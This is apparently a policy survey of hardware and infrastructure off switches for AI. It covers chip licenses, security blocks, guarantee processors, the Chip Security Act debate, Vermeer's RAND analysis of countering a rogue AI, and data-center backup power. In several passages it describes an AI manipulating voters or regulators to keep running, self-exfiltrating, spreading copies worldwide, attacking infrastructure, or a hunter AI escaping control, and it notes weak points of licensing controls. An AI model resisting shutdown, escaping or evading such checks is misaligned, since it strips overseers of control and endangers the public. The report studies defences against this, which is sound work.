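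In Petrie's 2024 design, the owner applies for a license by sending the regulator the chip's identification number. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file that contains this number, the amount of work the license allows and a serial number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip, which has the matching public key in its firmware, checks the signature and checks that the identification number is its own. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of any license it has used, so that nobody can use the same license twice. The chip then adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts until it receives another license. An owner whose chips have no internet connection could apply by email and carry the licenses in by hand.

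Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100, that is just under seven days of continuous work. Because the meter counts cycles, not dates, an unused license doesn't expire. A chip in storage with a spare license could still run for about a week, long after the regulator had stopped issuing licenses. Petrie would therefore have the regulator ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licenses before granting more.

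Ansari reports that in RAND's scheme, a chip whose license has expired slows to 1% of its computing performance instead of stopping. This is easier on an honest owner whose paperwork is late, because the machine still responds and staff can see what is wrong. But it is a weaker way to stop a dangerous AI. A one-minute answer would take about 100 minutes, which would make most uses impractical, but 10,000 slowed chips could still do about as much work as 100 normal ones. A regulator that feared a loss of control would probably want a complete halt.

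RAND cited Intel's similar On Demand program as a commercial precedent. The program let customers pay to unlock features already present in their server processors, which shows that a chip company can build licensing into a product. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* reports that Intel archived the program's public code in November 2025. Critics had complained about paying again for circuits they had already bought, and it is unclear whether the program ever became popular. Customers who disliked licensing for extra features may object more strongly to a license that can disable the whole chip.

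Regulators can also tie licenses to attestation. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest renewing a license only after auditors have received evidence that the chip complied with the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies the same idea to hidden data centers. If undeclared servers couldn't get licenses, their owners would have to declare them or lose the use of them, so inspectors wouldn't need to find every building.

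But a license covers a whole chip, which may run many programs. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) instead proposes a signed allowance of computing for a single AI agent, which the people affected by the agent would vote to renew or refuse. The proposal excludes agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. The main problem it leaves open is that an agent might manipulate the voters. To keep running, an AI could also try to manipulate a regulator who decides on chip licenses.

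### Thousands of switches on one chip

In a firmware design, one mechanism controls whether the whole chip may run. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes replacing it with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block performs a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. Without up-to-date approval, the block stops performing that operation and the chip's results become useless. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to bypass most of the blocks individually without damaging the circuits around them.

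Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block then generates a large random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever grants permission, whom Petrie calls the authorizer. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance by a set amount. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero.

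Nobody can reuse an old license, because each request contains a fresh random number. Petrie's numbers are 128 bits long. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licenses a day, they would use 36 trillion licenses in five years. Even then, the chance that a new number matches an old one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

The blocks would take up little room. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit, or roughly 40,000 transistors at four per gate. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the sum for 10,000 blocks is:

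10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

This assumes a transistor in a security block takes up about as much space as any other, which is good enough for an estimate. Petrie notes that, besides taking up space, thousands of extra circuits could complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop an honest user's chip. The random numbers also have to leave the building, which may worry the operators of isolated data centers, who try to let out as little data as possible. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per request, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte numbers would send 160 kilobytes.

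Petrie argues that the design has to be a dead-man's switch, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Petrie and colleagues add that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block a stop signal. If the chip instead needs licenses to keep running, blocking them would only make it stop sooner.

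Since the chips would start from zero, they would need new licenses after a power cut before they could run a model again. Cutting the power for a few seconds could therefore keep a site off for as long as the authorizer wished. This would make ordinary blackouts worse, because a hospital's AI servers would stay off after power returned if the blackout had also taken down the connection to the authorizer.

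### A guarantee processor, or the counters already there

An on-off switch treats all computing alike. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), could permit some uses of a chip and block others. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* argued that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure that nobody can flout them. Petrie and colleagues developed the idea in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency.

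The designers would put a second chip, the guarantee processor, between the accelerator and the outside world, and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor could inspect the data and instructions going in and out and block work that broke the rules. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could permanently disable the accelerator by blowing fuses. The designers keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The remote off switch would again be a license that expires.

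The most useful rule for shutdown might be to have a guarantee processor encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only specific approved devices could decrypt them. A stolen file would then be useless on any other machine, and shutting down the approved devices would stop the model everywhere. This would also disable overlooked copies, which neither a power cut nor a simple license does. It works only for models that have never left such hardware unencrypted. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could govern only the most compute-intensive AI, since determined people will always find some computing hardware without it.

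The guarantee processor can be separate from the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that can also enforce rules. The network card already handles data passing between the server and the rest of the data center, so the guarantee processor would have direct access to that data without relying on the accelerator's internal workings.

A cheaper option uses the performance counters already on the chip. On the H100, these record arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use, mainly to help programmers find faults. According to Ansari, the RAND researchers thought added logic could compare these counts with a maximum set by a license.

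| Design | Where the control sits | What it could do | Main weakness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of places in the chip's own circuits | Stop a chip that lacks current approval | No single protective boundary around the blocks |
| Guarantee processor | Beside the accelerator, in a sealed enclosure | Stop the chip, or enforce detailed rules about its work | A single point of failure, with an unknown cost in speed |
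| Existing performance counters | Already on the accelerator | Measure use and, with added logic, cap it | Accessible through firmware and not built to resist tampering |

Ansari would use the counters first, for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements, where the chip's owner may be trying to cheat. A loss of control doesn't quite fit either case, because the company may be cooperating fully while the AI on its servers is not. The AI can't physically open an enclosure, but it may be very good with software. Counters that are accessible through firmware therefore seem a poor choice for this purpose, even with an honest operator.

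### How long should a license last?

Suppose a license lasts one day and a chip renews it every hour, so the chip always has between 23 and 24 hours of permission left. At noon on Monday the regulator decides that the model on the chip is dangerous and refuses all further renewals. The chip stops between 11 a.m. and noon on Tuesday.

Now suppose that nothing is wrong with the model and the chip's owner, a hospital, has followed every rule, but a cyberattack takes the regulator's servers offline at noon on Monday. If the servers are still down on Tuesday, the hospital's chip also stops between 11 a.m. and noon. The chip can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection, because either way it stops receiving licenses. An honest user's chip can therefore keep running through an outage for only about as long as a dangerous model can keep running after a refusal, and a regulator can't shorten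 one period without shortening the other.

A day is a long time in an emergency, since the 1.4 terabytes of weights in Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take only about three hours to copy at one gigabit per second. The scheme's main attraction is that the copies would need licensed chips to run on, but this holds only if nearly all suitable chips require licenses. Petrie leans toward protecting honest users and suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval for compulsory firmware updates, which would be far too slow for an emergency. They would let the authorities shorten this interval when necessary, but a chip that already had permission to run for three months could presumably do so before the new rule affected it.

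Shorter licenses also have to be issued more often. A million chips with 10,000 security blocks each would need 10 billion licenses per renewal, or about 116,000 a second with daily renewal and 2.8 million a second with hourly renewal. A large computing service could probably issue them that fast, but every data center in the scheme would then depend on that service around the clock.

Petrie and colleagues offer a partial solution. When a license expires, the chip could fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, such as work in small clusters or particular models that the authorities have approved as safe. The hospital could then keep running its approved model through an outage of any length, while large training runs stopped. But the hospital could rely on the approval only if it were irrevocable, and Petrie and colleagues warn that people may discover a model's dangers only long after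 its release. If the approved model turned out to be dangerous, refusing to renew the license would not stop it.

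## The case against remote switches in hardware

If AI chips need licenses to run, an attacker who disrupts the licensing body for long enough can stop them all, and a thief with the body's signing key could keep a dangerous chip running. Opponents of remote switches include Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, its trade association, some cybersecurity specialists and the Chinese government. Most were arguing about chip smuggling into China, not runaway AI, but much of what they say applies to any switch that someone other than the chip's owner controls.

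### Nvidia's objections

In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia wrote that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways around a system's normal protections) and never should.

Nvidia's main argument is that a switch would be a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a computer in layers, so that an intruder who gets through one still faces the next. A switch inside the chip sits beneath all of these layers, so an intruder who gained control of it could shut the machine down regardless of its other defenses. Nvidia cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018 and that governments and companies hurried to fix. The flaws were accidental, and experienced designers had overlooked them for years. The circuits and code of an off switch could contain a similar mistake, and every chip of the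 same design would share it.

Nvidia also lists machines that use its chips, among them CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles. Most of these are not relevant to the serious proposals, which concern data center accelerators. But hospitals and banks use data centers too, so a faulty switch could still do a lot of harm.

Some supporters of switches cite the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone. Nvidia replies that this is optional software under the owner's control, whereas a kill switch would be like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. That distinction is fair, but it leaves room for a switch that the owner holds. Richard Ho of OpenAI asked for kill switches in AI hardware a month after Nvidia's post, and a company could use an owner-held switch to stop an AI on its own servers. Such a switch would not help against a smuggler,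 who wants the chip to keep running.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group, makes this case against the licensing schemes that RAND and the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024. American and allied governments buy the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who found a flaw in a mechanism meant for use against smugglers could disable military or medical systems, and people could die if those systems had no backup. Older chips would keep their flaws even after designers improved the mechanism. The group says such schemes could "effectively create a backdoor." It uses the word loosely, since the designs are public, but attackers can exploit flaws in public designs too. Nobody knows how likely such an attack is, because chip licensing has never been run on anything like this scale.

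### What happened to the Clipper chip

Both Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy point to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls and data while letting investigators listen in. Each chip contained its own secret key, and the government kept a copy, split between two federal agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field," which contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority could collect the two halves of the chip's key, recover the call's key and decrypt the call.

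In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip. His paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, described how users could keep the chip's encryption without sending a valid copy of the field the government needed to decrypt their messages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy instead describes the flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the backdoor. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and its support in Congress and the Clinton administration collapsed.

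The Clipper episode is good evidence that an expert agency can get a control mechanism wrong and that customers may refuse to buy it. It is weaker evidence for Nvidia's claim that a switch would be "a gift to hackers," because the flaw Blaze found let users block the government's access but did not expose anyone's calls. If an off switch failed in the same way, dangerous chips would keep running. Clipper also gave the government a way to read private messages, which an off switch doesn't require.

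### Foreign buyers

Buyers abroad also worry that a foreign government could control the switch, even if it works as intended. At the end of July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration announced that it was investigating whether Nvidia's H20 chips could report their location or be shut down remotely. The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the Trump administration had recently decided to let the company sell it there again. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* notes that Nvidia's post came days after the announcement, so Nvidia was probably addressing the Chinese government as well as the American one.

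China's government has its own reasons to object, since tracking would make it harder to smuggle chips into the country and suspicion of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers. Still, few governments would be happy to run their hospitals and ministries on machines that another country could turn off. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that even location tracking would drive customers to Huawei, although Huawei's chips were then far behind. These forecasts come mainly from American companies and analysts, and are weak evidence of what buyers outside China think. Nvidia also has money at stake. It earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China last quarter, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

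Lost sales would also leave fewer chips that a remote switch could shut down, since an American off switch would not work on accelerators that a country bought from Huawei to avoid it.

### The Chip Security Act

In Congress, the dispute has centered on the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced in May 2025 with Democratic cosponsors in the House. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. Exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip had been diverted. The Senate version also required officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy took this as an opening for a kill switch, a reasonable reading because disabling a chip is one way of modifying its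 functionality.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also doubted that tracking would work, because a chip might be in Singapore, as its papers state, and still belong to a Chinese shell company that was using it to train a model. According to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the lobby group TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full review of their feasibility before Congress legislated.

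The committee passed a slower version of the bill in March 2026. According to Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Commerce would have a year to impose the first requirements, instead of 180 days, and two years to study stronger ones, instead of one. It could then choose whether to require the stronger mechanisms, and could take another two years to do so. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections without saying that they should be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips back before the auditors arrived. The concessions did not satisfy the Semiconductor Industry Association, which that month called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

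In June Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. Under the wording in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Commerce could accept several kinds of proof that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still has all the chips;
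- timed replies to a landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

The first two would suit a data center with no internet connection. Commerce could keep a register of each exported chip's location and user. It could also waive the rules if, among other conditions, it found that they overburdened American competitiveness.

Even in their strongest form, these measures would not shut down any chips. The register could help in an emergency by showing which foreign data centers had accelerators, but the amendment sets no requirements for chips inside the United States, where most of the computing power in large AI clusters is.

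### Does the bill rule out a kill switch?

*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answers the objections on behalf of the bill's supporters. The fund, which is the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware, and quotes a clause as evidence.

That clause in Huizenga's amendment is weaker than a ban. Under it, nothing in the section may be read as directing the commerce secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.) Supporters are therefore right that the bill doesn't require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the secretary to require one either, and another clause preserves the secretary's existing powers under export-control law. A court might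 take the wording as a sign that Congress disliked the idea, though an explicit ban would have removed the doubt.

### The defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures try to attach them to it, though not always successfully. In December 2025 negotiators left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) treated the omission as a victory for Nvidia.

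In July 2026 the Chip Security Act was added to a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. All three faced significant opposition from the technology industry, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Beijing condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). In August, three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep the bills (Chalfant, 2026).

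The administration seemed less eager. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that this was the last approval the bills needed to join the defense package. As of December 4 the negotiators had not released the final text, so the kill-switch clause and the list of accepted proofs could still differ from those in the June amendment.

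### Nvidia's change of position

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the tracking measures were feasible. He said they put nothing in writing, but in technical discussions they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is therefore the only source for this claim, although Nvidia's later actions make it easier to believe.

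On November 30 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that chips were being diverted.

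The announcement concerns identity and location and doesn't mention disabling chips, so it doesn't make Nvidia a supporter of off switches. But Nvidia had defended phone wiping as an optional feature, and some of its own customers will now have no choice about being tracked.

### The supporters' replies

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that a location check is not a remote switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that a software update would be enough to check a chip's location to within about 50 miles, and that these checks would neither reveal what the chip was computing nor change how it ran. A chip in the wrong country would keep working. Companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they found evidence of diversion or tampering.

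This is a good defense of the bill, but it doesn't help anyone who wants an off switch, and it may not reassure people who see tracking as a first step. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The system would check the license before the chip could connect. That plan is much closer to what Nvidia warned against.

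A second reply is that leaving chips unguarded is also risky. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. It argues that without a way to tell honest buyers from smugglers, Washington has to either restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate the smuggling, and that broad restrictions push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. A similar argument applies to a loss of control over AI, since a dangerous AI could also use unguarded chips. Neither side has estimated the probability of the disaster it fears, so it is hard to say which risk is larger.

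Supporters of chip licensing can also divide control among several parties. Petrie and colleagues suggested this for location checks, with landmarks that belong to different countries. For licenses, suppose that *n* bodies each hold a signing key and a chip needs valid signatures from any *k* of them:

- to stop an honest user's chip, an attacker must silence *n* − *k* + 1 bodies;
- to keep a forbidden chip running, a thief must steal *k* keys.

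If chips need signatures from three of five bodies to keep running, it would take three outages to stop them by accident and three stolen keys to keep them running without the bodies' consent. Requiring all five signatures would let a single outage stop the chips, while requiring only one would let a single stolen key keep them running. But the three-signature rule would slow a deliberate shutdown, because three bodies would have to refuse to sign before a dangerous chip stopped, and if they were rival governments, they might not agree in time.

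Dividing the keys among independent bodies, unlike the Clipper chip's two key holders, which were both US government agencies, would address much of the worry about one government holding the switch. It would do less to address Nvidia's first objection, because every chip would still check its licenses with the same circuits or code, and an attacker who found a flaw there might not need any keys.

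## The case that no physical option is reliable once AI has spread

Off switches in data centers and chips have to be ready before a dangerous AI escapes. Without them, a government might face copies of the AI in dozens of countries, on machines whose owners don't know they are there. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, considers what the United States could do at that point and finds nothing that would reliably work.

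### The emergency that Vermeer assumes

Vermeer considers only the worst kind of loss of control, in which the AI is built into important systems and can affect the physical world as well as computers. It can keep itself running without human maintenance, and its goals lead it to threaten people on a large scale. It has spread around the world or is about to. The authorities have concluded that it will probably soon cause a catastrophe that threatens the survival of the US government.

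Vermeer considers only options that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. Three might qualify: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI programs that would combat the rogue AI.

These conditions exclude many physical measures. Vermeer leaves out cutting power to data centers and isolating parts of a network because their effects are local. Vermeer also omits high-power microwave weapons and strikes on power or computing facilities, because a "cursory" look suggested that neither could easily reach the whole world. Vermeer thinks the local measures are probably essential to any complete strategy, and that cutting the power would probably be better than HEMP where the authorities know which sites to shut down.

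The paper assumes that the AI has spread and doesn't estimate how likely that is. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore don't apply to an AI still in a few known buildings.

### Disconnecting the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to keep a rogue AI from copying itself to more machines and to stop its copies from coordinating. Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet fast enough to matter. Its designers built it with many alternative routes, so traffic can go another way when one fails.

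Networks exchange traffic at internet exchange points. More than 1,000 of these have more than one network connected, and the Internet Society, a nonprofit, counts over 1,500 active ones. More than 600 undersea cables were in use or planned in early 2025, and such cables reportedly carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. Disconnecting all these exchanges and cables would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Even then, connections within countries and by satellite would remain. Large content companies also have private links, including their own undersea cables, that bypass the public exchanges.

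Traffic is unevenly spread across these routes, so a partial shutdown could still disrupt most of it and might cut off some regions entirely. Vermeer expects this to hinder a rogue AI but not stop it. A partial shutdown would probably do more to slow copying than to prevent coordination. Sending Kimi K3's weights takes about three hours at one gigabit per second and would take 13 days at ten megabits per second, but short messages between copies would get through easily at either speed. Vermeer also suspects that a capable AI could get around shutdowns carried out through software.

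Shutting down the internet would cause severe damage, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of factories and utilities all use it. The people hunting for the remaining copies of the AI would also have to organize their work without it.

Disconnection contains an AI but does not remove it. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, bases the response plan in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) on the difference between containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, and "threat neutralization," which eliminates it. If the authorities reconnected the network after containment alone, they would be roughly back where they started, because dormant copies on phones and home computers might start up again.

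The authorities could guard against this by leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely, or by replacing the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the AI had already caused near-existential damage. But Gruetzemacher thinks a partial shutdown could still be useful, even though the AI would probably keep spreading through the remaining connections.

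### AI against AI, and Vermeer's conclusions

Specialized AI programs might remove the copies. Vermeer describes "digital vermin," which would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI," which would find and delete it. A hunter could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But these tools are speculative, and a hunter with enough freedom to win might escape human control. It would also need the electricity and networks that physical measures would cut, so the order would matter. Vermeer suggests using the AI tools first, disconnecting the internet afterward, and keeping HEMP as an absolute last resort.

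Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, even if governments accepted heavy damage, because each tool depends on conditions that would be hard to meet. Vermeer also concludes that planning with other countries in advance could allow better responses, such as fast local and national action instead of one drastic American move, and that prevention is especially important because there may be no effective way to stop an AI once it has spread.

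The last conclusion rests on a search that covered three options and that Vermeer calls preliminary, so it does not establish that every physical measure would fail. The conclusion still makes it hard to justify neglecting prevention in the hope that somebody could turn off the internet later.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

A government would also have to recognize what kind of emergency it was in. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND tabletop exercise, "Robot Insurgency," that put players in this position. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. Vermeer coauthored the report, so it is not a fully independent check on his own paper.

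In each two-hour session, the players acted as senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. The scenario opened after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

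The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could have ruled out the right response a week later.

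Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. The players wanted to better defend critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and prepare ways to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. An off switch would therefore have been useful before they knew the cause, as long as it was precise.

The players doubted that the government had such a switch. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they didn't know which were most vulnerable or whether they could stop those without stopping everything. They would have needed help from the manufacturers, many of which might be foreign. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, though players in two runs also raised concerns about security and civil rights. Their ideas for attacking the AI itself ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic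 pulse weapons.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The scenario told them that the AI had spread widely, so their view isn't evidence that one really could. The exercise is more informative about decisions, suggesting that officials could lose valuable time working out whom to blame and would want more selective shutdown options than they currently have.

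Vermeer's paper and the exercise both involve a sudden crisis. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. A gradual loss of control would allow more time to coordinate with other countries, but there might never be an obvious moment to order a shutdown.

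### The case for resilience

If governments can't count on stopping an AI that has spread, they could prepare to function while it is loose. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for RAND, makes a broader version of this argument. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, drawing on Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Companies and governments should therefore limit what AI agents can reach and keep ways of working without them. For example, a utility could keep manual controls even if they cost more to run, and emergency services could keep radios that don't depend on AI.

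Jackson also wants data centers to be able to stop one customer's AI without turning off the whole building. This is difficult today because an operator may not be able to tell in time whose system is causing the trouble. The law may also be unclear. Firefighters can cut power to a burning building, but it is less obvious that a local official could cut power to a data center because they suspected an AI agent there was disrupting the water supply.

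Most of these measures work without anyone knowing who caused the incident, the question that divided the players in "Robot Insurgency." Jackson argues that they also make economic sense. In an illustrative calculation, a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival, but loses 5% less to AI accidents, eventually comes out ahead.

But Jackson sets aside the extreme scenario that Vermeer considers. Manual controls could keep the water running during an AI attack, but they would not stop the AI. In a loss of control, resilience may help mainly by making a drastic shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher proposes that governments restrict critical infrastructure only when an incident has done about as much damage as the restrictions would. If stockpiles and backup systems halved the harm from a shutdown, officials following this rule could order one after half as much damage. They might also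 be more willing to order one at all, and Gruetzemacher thinks this willingness could deter an AI that was considering seizing power.

A more ambitious aim is to protect infrastructure so well that even a superintelligent AI could not do catastrophic harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to another RAND paper, points out that such protection would also work against an AI acting for a rogue state or for a company trying to take over. Open-weight models would also be less of a worry, because safety would no longer depend on controlling every copy. Such protection would completely solve Vermeer's problem, but nobody has shown that it is possible.

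Making AI more resilient could make it harder to shut down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to strengthen its "AI ecosystem" so that rivals have less reason to start a conflict over it. They are concerned with hostile states, not rogue AI. But backup power and protection against attack would also make it harder for outsiders to shut down a data center in an emergency, unless its operator kept a reliable switch.

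### The reply from supporters of off switches

Supporters of off switches can accept most of Vermeer's findings. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute already had similar doubts. Supporters can argue that the findings are a reason to install controls in data centers and chips before an AI spreads.

Vermeer doesn't reject this reply. The paper's examples of prevention, which Vermeer does not rank, include the institute's campaign to shut down dangerous AI development, safety research, and AI systems that guard other AI. The paper also lists hardware-based options for future study.

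Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window," the short period after an AI has escaped control but before it has set up spare copies. During this window the AI still depends on computers that people can identify, so a switch at the data center could work. Gruetzemacher also recommends power plants with physical shutdown controls that hackers can't override, and dead-man's switches for robots. Gruetzemacher lists these as resilience measures, but they are also off switches, so resilience and shutdown overlap.

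The remaining disagreement is mostly about what governments would agree to build. Gruetzemacher thinks they could install automatic cutoffs now with fairly little political difficulty, because stock exchanges and nuclear plants already have similar devices. Preparing to shut down national networks or power to stop a hostile AI would be much harder politically. Gruetzemacher considers resilience more achievable than slowing AI development, but admits that it is unclear who could manage such a large program and that many of its measures might do little unless most countries adopted them. Chip licensing also depends on most countries adopting it.

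### What evidence would settle how far an AI could spread

Researchers could test on closed networks whether a model can complete each step needed to spread. It would have to get its weights past a company's security, obtain suitable machines by paying for them or breaking into them, start a working copy, and keep it running while defenders searched for it. If it reliably failed at any step, the worldwide spread that Vermeer assumes would be unlikely for that model. The Hugging Face breach doesn't show that a model could set itself up elsewhere, because the agents ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout.

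A better count of the world's accelerators would show how much room there is for copies of an AI. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million H100-equivalents are in operation. If 1% of them were in places that nobody supervised, and each had as much memory as an H100, they could hold nearly 9,000 copies of Kimi K3's weights, at 18 chips per copy. Home computers would add to this only if a large model split among them could run usefully. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI running this way but concedes that the computing and the delays might be excessive. Researchers could test this by running a large open model across ordinary home connections and timing its answers.

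Defenders would also need to know how quickly the copies multiply and how many of them a search would miss. If the surviving copies double at a steady rate and nobody removes any more, the time they take to return to their original number is:

recovery time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ share of copies missed)

If a worldwide search misses 1% of the copies and those copies double every day, the AI is back to full strength in less than a week. If they double every month, it takes more than six months, which might be long enough to find the rest. Investigators could estimate the share they would miss by running drills in which they look for harmless test programs hidden on volunteers' machines. A partial internet shutdown could help even if it left every copy running, because slower connections would lengthen the doubling time.

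## Does cutting grid power stop a data center?

Cutting the grid connection to a data center usually doesn't stop its computers, at least for the first several hours. Operators promise their customers nearly continuous service, so they build most sites to survive the loss of outside power. Anyone who wants to stop an AI this way also has to disconnect the backup supply on site or wait for its fuel to run out.

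### From the grid to the generators

When grid power fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the common designs in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Many sites use large battery units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, while others put small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the server racks. Some instead use a flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine starts. The batteries only need to last until the backup generators are running, usually a few minutes at most. The backup supply has to run the cooling too, because chips without cooling soon overheat and shut down.

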